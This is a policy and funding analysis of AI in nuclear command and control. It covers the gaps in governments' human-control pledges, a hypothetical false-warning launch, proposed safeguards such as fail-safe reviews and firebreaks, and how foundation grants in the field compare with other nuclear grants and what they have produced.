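The American proposal, by Lowther and McGiffin, raises a similar problem. It would have AI choose among responses that the president has approved in advance. A future administration could argue that this satisfies the Lima statement because a human made the decision and the machine only applied it. Most people would probably reject that argument, but the two governments never agreed on a definition that would exclude it. The wording of resolution 80/23 is better on this point, because it is hard to deny that a system that selects and orders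 a strike by itself would "autonomously initiate decisions".

Switzerland voted for the resolution but told the committee that the text did not address what is specific about human control of nuclear weapons. One such feature is the short time for a decision. A president might have two or three minutes to approve a nuclear launch, while a pilot who approves an airstrike may be able to watch the target for an hour. Another is that nobody can recall the missiles after launch, so a person cannot keep control by stopping them when something goes wrong, as the supervisor of a factory robot can.

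"Oversight" is equally vague. It could mean that an officer watches the program as it works, that engineers test it every year, or that a legislature receives a report. According to RSIS, the questions governments still have to answer include how to define control, what standard to set for oversight and how to hold people accountable.

### What an unverified promise is worth

Supporters can fairly say that these promises require almost nothing of governments. Mexico told the committee that its resolution needed no funding and created no new process, and a government that never intended to automate a launch gives up nothing by saying so. A written policy can also be useful inside that government. An engineer or procurement officer who receives a design for automatic launch can cite the policy to reject it, even if no foreign inspector ever visits.

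A promise of human control also makes some uses of a dead hand harder. An automated nuclear threat, like the one that Schwartz and Horowitz studied, works only if the other side knows about it, so a government making such a threat would have to break its promise openly. A system meant only to guarantee retaliation can be kept secret, as the Soviet Union kept Perimeter for years, so a country could use one today and break its promise without anyone noticing.

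The low cost that makes these promises easy to obtain also makes them weak evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government sees a 10 percent chance that its rival plans to automate launches. A rival without such a plan would promise human control 95 percent of the time, and a rival with one would make the same promise 80 percent of the time, because lying is cheap. After hearing the promise, the government should lower its estimate only to about 8.6 percent:

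(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 0.086.

If verification raised the risk of exposure enough that only 30 percent of the rivals with a plan would make the promise, the estimate would fall to 3.4 percent, and the promise would be far more reassuring.

Declarations of human control would be hard to verify because satellites cannot detect what software a command system runs. Even if inspectors could tell what a program was for, which Lin doubts, engineers could install a different version after the inspection. The host government would also have good reason to refuse inspections, since anyone who understood its command software well enough to verify it might learn how to attack it. The General Assembly asked only for voluntary reports in which governments explain themselves, with no way for others to check them.

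The American commission on AI hoped that even unverified promises would reduce the incentive to build risky command systems. This might work between governments that already trust each other somewhat, but it would work less well between the United States and Russia in 2026, when no treaty limits their long-range nuclear weapons.

There is little sign so far that the promises lead to further talks. A year after Lima, China abstained on a resolution that took note of China's own statement, and the United States voted against it. The idea has spread only a little. The Assembly used the Lima wording to urge other countries to make similar declarations, and India stated its own position when it explained its vote. Whether grants helped produce any of these texts is a separate question.

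### A launch that keeps the promises

A hypothetical case shows the gap in the promises most clearly. A president is in the second week of a conventional war with another nuclear power when satellites detect a burst of heat near the enemy's missile fields. The heat comes from a fire at a fuel depot.

A machine-learning program classifies the heat as the launch of forty missiles. A second program merges the satellite and radar data. The radars show nothing, but the enemy has been jamming them for days, and the program has learned from simulations to discount an empty screen during jamming. It reports an attack with high confidence.

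Meanwhile, a language model summarizes the week's intelligence. The summary includes a report, which another AI tool wrote from an ambiguous message, that the enemy's leaders have left their capital. A planning program then ranks the options for retaliation and puts launching silo-based missiles first, because they may not survive the attack.

Officers read the assessment to the president over the emergency line. The president asks whether they are sure and is told that confidence is high. With three minutes left, the president chooses the first option and confirms his or her identity with a code. Launch crews receive the order, check it and turn their keys.

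A human made the decision, in line with what the United States and China affirmed in Lima, and people carried it out, as the defense act for fiscal 2025 requires. Political leaders kept control throughout, so a British prime minister in the same position would have kept Britain's promise too. The president gave the order, so the software did not "autonomously initiate" anything. Only the broader 2022 commitments offer grounds for a complaint, because the programs were critical to informing the decision. The government could answer that an analyst had clicked to accept each program's output and was therefore in the loop.

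Adding more people would not necessarily help. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that five people in turn have to accept the warning: an analyst, two commanders, an adviser and the president. If each of them looked at the evidence separately and had a 50 percent chance of catching the mistake, a false warning would get past all five about 3 percent of the time. But in this case only the analyst sees the sensor data. The other four see the AI assessment and have a 10 percent chance each of rejecting it. The false warning now gets through about 33 percent of the time:

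0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.33.

The number of people who can check the evidence matters more than the number who have to approve. Both arrangements have five humans in the loop, but one is ten times as dangerous as the other. If one of the commanders could also see the raw data, with the same 50 percent chance of catching the mistake, the figure would fall to 18 percent.

The calculation also shows that human approval helps even in the bad arrangement. A fully automatic system would launch every time the programs made this mistake, while the five people would stop the launch two times out of three. People similarly stopped the operation against the Chinese ship, but they had time to check and the original data were still available, neither of which the promises guarantee.

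### Making the promises matter

Isabelle Williams recommends fail-safe reviews, which independently examine how someone could use nuclear weapons by accident, by mistake or without authority. The United States carried out its first between 1990 and 1992, under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations. Congress ordered another in the defense act for fiscal 2022.

A review of the imaginary launch would start with the president's briefing and trace every statement back to its source. The reviewers would mark which sources were AI programs and check whether any reports that seemed separate came from the same data. They would ask who could see the sensor readings and how long it took to open them. Then they could feed a false warning into an exercise without telling the participants and see who caught it. In this case, they would probably find that the merging program discounted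 empty radar screens during jamming.

A government can conduct such a review alone, without a treaty or an agreed definition of human control. Officials with security clearances would see the real software. But the findings would be secret, so a rival would learn only that a review had taken place. A defense ministry might also choose reviewers who were unlikely to embarrass it. Legislators could reduce that risk by appointing some of the reviewers themselves and requiring an unclassified summary.

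Kimball's firebreaks would build human control into the equipment instead of relying on a government's promise. If AI in early warning has no physical connection to the launch system, a software error can reach that system only through a person. The Soviet launch channels, which stayed disconnected in peacetime, worked on a similar principle. Inspectors could also confirm a physical separation more easily than they could confirm what a large body of code is for, although few governments would let foreigners into a command post.

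A physical gap would not have stopped the launch in the example, because people carried the false warning across it. Stopping the launch would have required an automated firebreak earlier in the process. For instance, if the radar and satellite data disagreed, the planning program could withhold all strike options until two officers had looked at both and recorded their reasons. In a real attack, this might delay a president's decision by a minute or more, and commanders who feared that delay might insist on a way to bypass the barrier. Engineers would have to test whether officers used the pause to look at the data or learned to click through it.

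Kimball also recommends keeping AI out of nuclear target selection. That would have removed the ranked list that put the silo-based missiles first. The president would still have had the false assessment, but no program would have turned it into a recommendation.

Technical talks could deal with the objection that nobody agrees on the terms. Governments could list the steps from detection to launch and say which ones a person must approve, who that person is and what they can see. They could do this without first defining AI or revealing any code. Russia says it wants such discussions mainly among states with nuclear weapons, and India says the subject needs more deliberation. Inviting both countries to these talks would test whether they mean it. A modest first result might be for all five recognized nuclear powers to adopt the 2022 wording on informing a decision, since three of them already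 have.

Congress could also strengthen American policy on its own by turning the statement in the defense act into a condition on spending. The Pentagon could then not buy nuclear warning software until an official had certified that officers could still see the separate sensor feeds. Certification can become a formality, but it would at least make a named person responsible.

A change of posture would help the president in the example more than any of these measures. The three-minute deadline came from the plan to launch silo-based missiles before they were hit. A president who intended to wait for detonations could have used the rest of the flight time to question the assessment, and would have seen half an hour after the first alarm that no warheads had landed. No other government can verify such an intention, and a president could abandon it during a crisis. Other governments could use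 satellites to verify that the silo-based missiles had been retired, but the United States would then have to rely more on its submarines and bombers.

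## How the funding compares with other nuclear grants, and what it has bought

Since September 2024, foundations have announced about $900,000 for projects devoted entirely to AI in nuclear operations. They have also made several grants on the subject without publishing the amounts. Some of this money pays for the Arms Control Association's study of firebreaks, so the effort to turn promises of human control into working safeguards depends partly on this funding. A donor considering another grant would want to know whether the subject is still neglected and what the earlier grants achieved.

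### A field without its largest funder

The MacArthur Foundation announced in 2021 that it would leave the nuclear field, but estimates of how much it had been giving differ by a factor of more than two. Longview Philanthropy cites a funders' index in which MacArthur accounted for 54 percent of $51.9 million in nuclear grants in 2018, or about $28 million. It also cites the consulting firm ORS Impact, which estimated MacArthur's share at 45 percent of an $81 million field, or about $36 million. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma 2022) put MacArthur's average between 2014 and 2020 at about $15 million a year, out of roughly $47 million. Alexandra Toma worked for the Peace and Security Funders Group, whose data she used, and a Founders Pledge fund helped pay for the report.

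Part of the gap arises because the totals vary so much from year to year. *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a question on a forecasting website, lists totals from the funders' database that fall from $83.7 million in 2018 to $27.2 million in 2021. The actual fall may be smaller. The 2018 figure is 61 percent higher than the index's count of $51.9 million for that year, perhaps because some foundations report their grants late. If the 2021 total later grew by the same percentage, it would reach about $44 million, and Ruhl's estimate of $30 million a year would be too low.

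Estimating funding for more recent years means adding up announcements. Carnegie Corporation of New York announced $3.2 million in October 2025 and $8.2 million in January 2026, when the consortium's other funders contributed about $2.5 million more. Nuclear work therefore received at least about $14 million in four months, though some of these grants cover two years.

MacArthur left gradually, spending more than $30 million on closing grants between 2020 and 2023, according to its *Nuclear Challenges Capstone’s Final Grantees*. Longview planned to give around $10 million a year. Toma therefore expected a shortfall of only about $5 million a year after 2023. An earlier rough calculation by Founders Pledge had put it above $7 million. Toma was more worried about losing large, flexible, multiyear grants, and predicted a brain drain that might be irreversible. Even before MacArthur left, the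 U.S. government was spending more than a thousand times as much on nuclear weapons as private donors spent on nuclear issues.

These figures support giving to nuclear work in general. They don't favor AI over arms control or crisis channels, which lost the same funder.

### How much goes to AI, and how new it is

The table lists grants that concern AI and nuclear weapons directly, or that cover AI as part of a wider subject.

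| Date | Funder and recipient | Subject | Announced sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | Carnegie to SIPRI | Machine learning and nuclear stability | $400,000 |
| June 2021 | Carnegie to IST | New technology and nuclear stability | None given |
| September 2024 | Future of Life Institute to Federation of American Scientists | AI and global risks, including nuclear | $1.5 million |
| September 2024 | Carnegie to SIPRI | Military AI and nuclear escalation | None given |
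| November 2024 | Longview to IST | AI in NC3 | None given |
| September 2025 | Carnegie to Arms Control Association and partners | Safety measures for AI in nuclear operations | $500,000 |
| December 2025 | Longview to IST | AI in NC3, second phase | None given |
| December 2025 | Carnegie to IST | AI training for nuclear specialists | $400,000 |
| January 2026 | Consortium to Perry World House | Confidence-building on emerging technologies | $385,000 |

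Foundations were funding this work long before Longview. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Stockholm International Peace Research Institute* page dates its grant for machine learning and strategic stability to September 2017, seven years before Longview first backed the Institute for Security and Technology (IST). The sum comes from Ford's article, dated December 2019, which also lists $450,000 for the Australian National University to study how AI and better sensors were changing the hunt for submarines. Carnegie also supported CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and International Stability Project*. An even earlier Carnegie competition, described in Inside Philanthropy's *Can Nukes Get Any Scarier?* (2015), supported research on escalation in cyber conflict.

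IST, too, had already worked on the subject. Its 2021 grant from Carnegie Corporation of New York paid for 14 months of work on several technological risks, including trends in command and control. In October 2024, a month before Longview's first grant, IST's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024) described a project with the forecasting platform Metaculus in which professional forecasters were estimating how likely various confidence-building measures for AI in NC3 were to succeed. Longview funded a longer program on NC3 itself, rather than on new technology in general.

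The two main funders are also less independent of each other than they seem. Carl Robichaud, who directs Longview's nuclear program, led nuclear grantmaking at Carnegie for more than a decade. He is the Carnegie officer in Ford's article who warns that machine learning and cyberattacks have shortened the time for decisions. Carnegie and Longview agree that AI deserves attention partly because of one person's judgment, so their agreement is weaker evidence for a donor than two separate endorsements would be.

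Estimating AI's share of nuclear philanthropy requires some guesses. The Future of Life Institute spread its $1.5 million over nuclear weapons, biology, military autonomy and cybersecurity. If a quarter went to nuclear questions, that would be $375,000. If the three grants since 2024 without published sums were about $450,000 each, similar to Carnegie's, they would add $1.35 million. The $900,000 for dedicated projects would bring the total to about $2.6 million between September 2024 and January 2026. At $30 million a year, all nuclear philanthropy would come to about $42 million in that time, so AI's share would be around 6 percent.

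Counting three broader projects would raise the share to about 9 percent: Perry World House's project, the Federation of American Scientists' study of mobile missiles and submarines, and a $500,000 project at the Rhode Island School of Design on how new technologies affect nuclear decisions in a crisis. With or without them, the share is higher than the roughly 3 percent that Ruhl found for right-of-boom work in 2023.

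Foundations have also made single grants for other nuclear work that exceed everything announced for dedicated AI projects. Longview's first nuclear grant, in 2022, was $1.6 million to the Council on Strategic Risks, mainly for policies to make escalation less likely. Carnegie Corporation of New York gave the Federation of American Scientists $2 million in 2024. Even the Future of Life Institute has put more into modeling the effects of nuclear war. Its *FLI September 2022 Newsletter* (2022) announced at least $3 million for that research, twice the institute's later grant to the federation.

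AI in NC3 therefore gets little money, but so does almost everything else in the nuclear field. Toma observed in 2022 that Carnegie and Open Philanthropy, another large foundation, already supplied much of the money for emerging technologies. She also warned new funders not to start favorite projects at the expense of groups already doing good work.

### What the consortium chose

The Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers is the best recent evidence of the funders' priorities, because its members had to choose among proposals on every kind of nuclear risk. Carnegie Corporation of New York launched it in April 2025 with up to $10.2 million, including up to $4 million of its own, and Axios reported that the money would last two years. That is up to about $5.1 million a year, close to the shortfall Toma predicted. But Toma's forecast already included Longview's planned giving and assumed that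 Carnegie would stay, so the consortium probably filled only part of the gap.

Nearly 500 applicants responded to the first call. Carnegie Corporation of New York announced in January 2026 that twelve projects would share $5.44 million. The table below groups the projects by main subject.

| Subject | Projects | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear risks in outer space | 3 | $1,362,000 | 25% |
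| Escalation after limited nuclear use | 2 | $1,330,000 | 24% |
| Crisis channels and relations between rivals | 3 | $947,500 | 17% |
| Effects of nuclear war | 1 | $491,000 | 9% |
| Size of China's nuclear program | 1 | $473,500 | 9% |
| Simulations of escalation | 1 | $450,000 | 8% |
| Emerging technologies | 1 | $385,000 | 7% |

No project has AI in its title. Perry World House's project is the only one that mentions emerging technologies, and it received less than either the project on the effects of war or the $440,000 project on crisis channels. Work on outer space received more than three times as much as Perry World House's project. The two projects on limited nuclear use fit Ruhl's preference for right-of-boom work better than the argument for AI.

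Titles don't always show what a project does, however. According to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026), Search for Common Ground will build its simulations of escalation with multiple AI agents. That project uses AI as a research tool and doesn't study how nuclear forces use it. The title of Perry World House's project mentions US-China competition and risks from emerging technologies, so the project may well cover AI among other things. AI's share of the money is about 15 percent on a generous count and at most 7 percent on a strict one.

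The awards also depend on who applied. Researchers with an AI project may have applied instead to Carnegie's own call on new technologies, which came out five months before the consortium's. The consortium's choices are still hard to reconcile with the Global Challenges Foundation's view that AI in NC3 is the most serious long-term risk of military AI, although that foundation joined only as the awards were announced.

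Longview supported ten of the twelve projects. Founders Pledge, which had called military AI under-studied and under-funded, appears by name only on the grant for crisis channels. Carnegie paid $400,000 of that grant's $440,000, which leaves about $40,000 from Founders Pledge.

Longview Philanthropy says the first-round proposals that the consortium considered promising totaled more than $68 million, so the consortium could fund about 8% of that amount. This supports the claim that nuclear work is short of money.

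Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Second Call for Proposals* (2026) mentions AI in one of three focus areas, alongside space and cyber. Applicants could ask for between $50,000 and $1 million, and the consortium expected to decide in late fall or winter 2026. It does not appear to have announced any awards by early December. The AI share of this round will be a better test than the share in the first round, because Longview now says it has a "particular focus" on AI and nuclear weapons.

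### What the grants have produced

So far the money has mostly paid for research, meetings and training. SIPRI completed its 2017 project with three volumes of essays by experts from different regions and a final report. According to SIPRI, the report urged nuclear-armed states to work together on basic AI safety problems, explore AI's uses in arms control and agree on concrete limits to AI in nuclear forces. Researchers are proposing much the same things in 2026, so governments either ignored sound advice or received advice too general to use.

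The European Leadership Network, a partner in the Arms Control Association's project, leans toward the second explanation. Its paper *Firebreaks* describes earlier recommendations on AI and nuclear operations as "tentative and scattershot", partly because military AI is new and nuclear operations are secret. The project is supposed to produce a list of specific safeguards, test them in tabletop exercises for the United States, and then ask experts on other nuclear powers whether the safeguards would work there. If the exercises show that officers can use a safeguard under time pressure, the $500,000 will have bought something that earlier grants did not.

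Longview's support for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) has produced less than the announcement promised. Robichaud praised the project in November 2024 for going beyond appeals for more research. Its first phase centered on a workshop in April 2025. The conclusions IST reported in December 2025 were largely that more research was needed, including realistic wargames and a way to certify AI for military use. The second phase set up an executive committee and four working groups to advise the Pentagon, Strategic Command and other governments. A year of preparation is not unusual for work with secretive institutions, but a donor should ask to see the resulting standards before paying for a third phase.

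The Federation of American Scientists brought more than 60 people together in February 2026 and published policy options the following month, including a way to report incidents. The project ended in May with a report on how AI risks in different fields combine, which the federation presented at a gala in Washington (Federation of American Scientists, 2026). Senator Markey's contribution to the February meeting is weak evidence of influence, since he had already proposed a law against autonomous nuclear launch in 2023, before the grant.

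Carnegie's training program at the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) is too new to judge. *IST Launches the Andrew Carnegie AI–Nuclear Policy Accelerator* (2026) describes a program running from March to December 2026, with five days of technical training near San Francisco, monthly online seminars and group projects. Participants keep their jobs, and IST looks for people with at least seven to ten years of experience who can influence policy soon. After the first group's week in California, Murphy wrote in *Two Black Boxes* that AI developers and nuclear policymakers urgently need to understand each other's work.

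The program is cheap. Carnegie expects 25 to 30 participants a year for two years, so its $400,000 comes to between $6,700 and $8,000 a person. If one of them later persuaded a procurement office to keep separate sensor displays, the grant would seem well worth the money. But applicants from the United States and its allies and partners get preference for the first group, so the program will do little at first about Russia or China, where outsiders know least. The consortium's 2026 rules also reflect skepticism about training in general, since they require applicants to explain how greater expertise would reduce nuclear risk.

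Some of the most useful results may be those that weaken the case for AI grants, because a foundation that keeps funding skeptics is more likely to notice if it has chosen the wrong problem. Mian and Glaser, both Carnegie grantees, see little sign that recent technology has changed nuclear strategy. James McKeon, the Carnegie program officer, told the foundation's magazine that disagreement among grantees is "a good thing".

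### Which policy changes could the grants have caused?

Most of the government declarations came too early for the grants to have influenced them. The American, British and French commitments of 2022 came two years before the grants from Longview and the Future of Life Institute. Biden and Xi met in Lima fifteen days after the Institute for Security and Technology announced Longview's support, too soon for the project to have affected the meeting. The American defense act of December 2024 came before the Arms Control Association's grant. The UN resolution of December 2025 came less than three months after that grant, when the research had barely begun.

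Carnegie's earlier grants to SIPRI, IST and CNAS may have influenced the 2022 commitments, since officials had time to read the resulting work. Founders Pledge's support for talks between Americans and Chinese may have influenced Lima. But nobody has published evidence that a particular report or meeting changed the wording of a text or persuaded a government to accept it.

Toma explains that such evidence is rare because politicians seldom admit that a campaign changed their minds on a nuclear treaty, and it is hard to get them on the record about why they wrote a policy the way they did. Nuclear policy is also slow to change, and progress in one country may not last unless others follow.

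An evaluator could still look for better evidence than a comparison of dates. Drafts of an official text might contain a phrase that first appeared in a grantee's paper. Former government negotiators could say in confidential interviews what they knew before a dialogue and what they learned there. Interviews with officials who did not attend would also help, because if they reached the same position, the dialogue was probably not decisive.

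Even if funded talks did influence an outcome, they would usually deserve only part of the credit. If the Lima statement had a 60 percent chance of happening anyway and the talks raised that to 70 percent, the funders paid for a 10-percentage-point increase in its likelihood. The value of that increase depends on how much danger the statement removes, which may be little, since it covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

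Policy victories can also be temporary. Toma's examples of past success are the Nuclear Security Summits, the Iran nuclear deal and New START. The United States left the Iran deal in 2018, and New START has expired. Grants that helped produce the two agreements may still have been worthwhile, because several years of limits and inspections reduce risk, but their benefits should not be counted as permanent.

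The lack of a proven success so far is weak evidence about whether AI grants can work. If every $5 million had a 10 percent chance of causing an important policy change, and foundations had spent about $5 million on AI and nuclear weapons since 2017, there would be a 90 percent chance of seeing no such change. If the chance were only 1 percent, there would be a 99 percent chance of seeing none, so the record so far fits both estimates almost equally well.

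### AI work and crisis channels

A donor choosing between a grant on AI and another nuclear grant can compare them by multiplying three numbers for each: the yearly chance of nuclear war, the share of that chance due to the problem the grant addresses, and the fraction of that share the grant would remove. The numbers below are only illustrative, and compare $5 million for safer use of AI in NC3 with $5 million for crisis channels between rivals.

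| | AI in NC3 | Crisis channels |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Share that runs through the problem | 5% | 30% |
| Proportion of that share removed by $5 million | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| Reduction in yearly chance of war | 2.5 in 10 million | 3 in 10 million |

Crisis channels come out slightly ahead, but if AI's share of the risk were 10 percent instead of 5, AI work would remove 5 in 10 million and come out well ahead. The two are equal at 6 percent. The yearly chance of war doesn't affect the ranking, because it multiplies both estimates. It matters only to a donor comparing nuclear work with something else, such as preventing pandemics.

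The 0.1 percent for AI could represent a 1 percent chance that the grant leads a government to adopt a safeguard that removes a tenth of the risk from AI in NC3. The figure for crisis channels is lower because governments have known about hotlines for decades, and the ones that refuse to use them usually have political reasons. A donor who thinks a grantee has an unusual opening, such as an invitation from both sides of a dispute, should raise that estimate.

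AI's share might reasonably be anywhere from 1 to 20 percent, and the proportion that $5 million removes might be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.5 percent. Combining the highest values gives a result 1,000 times as large as combining the lowest. Given that range, the 20 percent difference between AI work and crisis channels in the table is far too small to show which is the better use of funding.

For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, 110 nuclear experts and 41 forecasters with strong records estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least ten million people by 2045, and how six policies would affect that risk. Crisis-communication networks and fail-safe reviews scored highest, according to the Open Nuclear Network's *ONN Webinar Recap*. This gives some support to both kinds of grant, because a fail-safe review would examine AI along with everything else in NC3. The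 Open Nuclear Network collaborated on the study and belongs to PAX sapiens, a member of the consortium, so the study isn't a completely independent check on the funders' views.

The shares in the table are probably the weakest inputs. *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (a research institute separate from Carnegie Corporation), reports extraordinary uncertainty in numerical estimates of escalation. The forecasters disagreed deeply about which paths to nuclear use were most likely and how far the original crisis would shape what followed, and more careful arithmetic cannot remove that disagreement.

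The table also covers only one year of benefits. A requirement for separate sensor displays might stay in a warning system for twenty years, while a crisis channel might last five before a change of government closed it. In that case, AI work would reduce the risk by a total of 50 in 10 million, and crisis channels by 15 in 10 million. AI work would lose this advantage if new software made the requirement obsolete within a few years, which seems quite possible for rules about particular models but less likely for rules about what officers can see.

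The two kinds of work also overlap. If an AI error had led Americans to board the Chinese ship in 2026, a working channel between the two armed forces might have kept the crisis from growing. Crisis channels therefore reduce some of the risk attributed to AI in the table. But a safeguard inside NC3 would not help in a crisis over Taiwan in which every warning system worked properly.

Someone with more than $5 million to give should also consider that the best opportunities are funded first. If AI's share is 10 percent, the first $5 million removes 5 in 10 million. If the second $5 million achieves only half as much, spending $10 million on AI would remove 7.5 in 10 million, while splitting it evenly between AI and crisis channels would remove 8. The case for splitting is strongest in a field this small, where $5 million is probably more than foundations have spent on AI in NC3 since 2024.

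A donor could pay to investigate AI's share of the risk before choosing what to fund. If the share is equally likely to be 2 or 10 percent, AI work removes 3 in 10 million on average, the same as crisis channels. A donor who knew the true share could fund AI work when it would remove 5 and crisis channels when AI work would remove only 1, for an average of 4. If the study cost $500,000 of the $5 million, the average would fall to 3.6, still a fifth more than without the study.

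That assumes the study gets the answer right. If it were right only three times out of four, the average would be about 3.15, barely better than guessing. Researchers who rely on public documents may do worse, because the facts that matter most are classified. Before paying for such a study, a donor should find out whether officials with access to the systems will help, at least by telling the researchers which of their assumptions are wrong.
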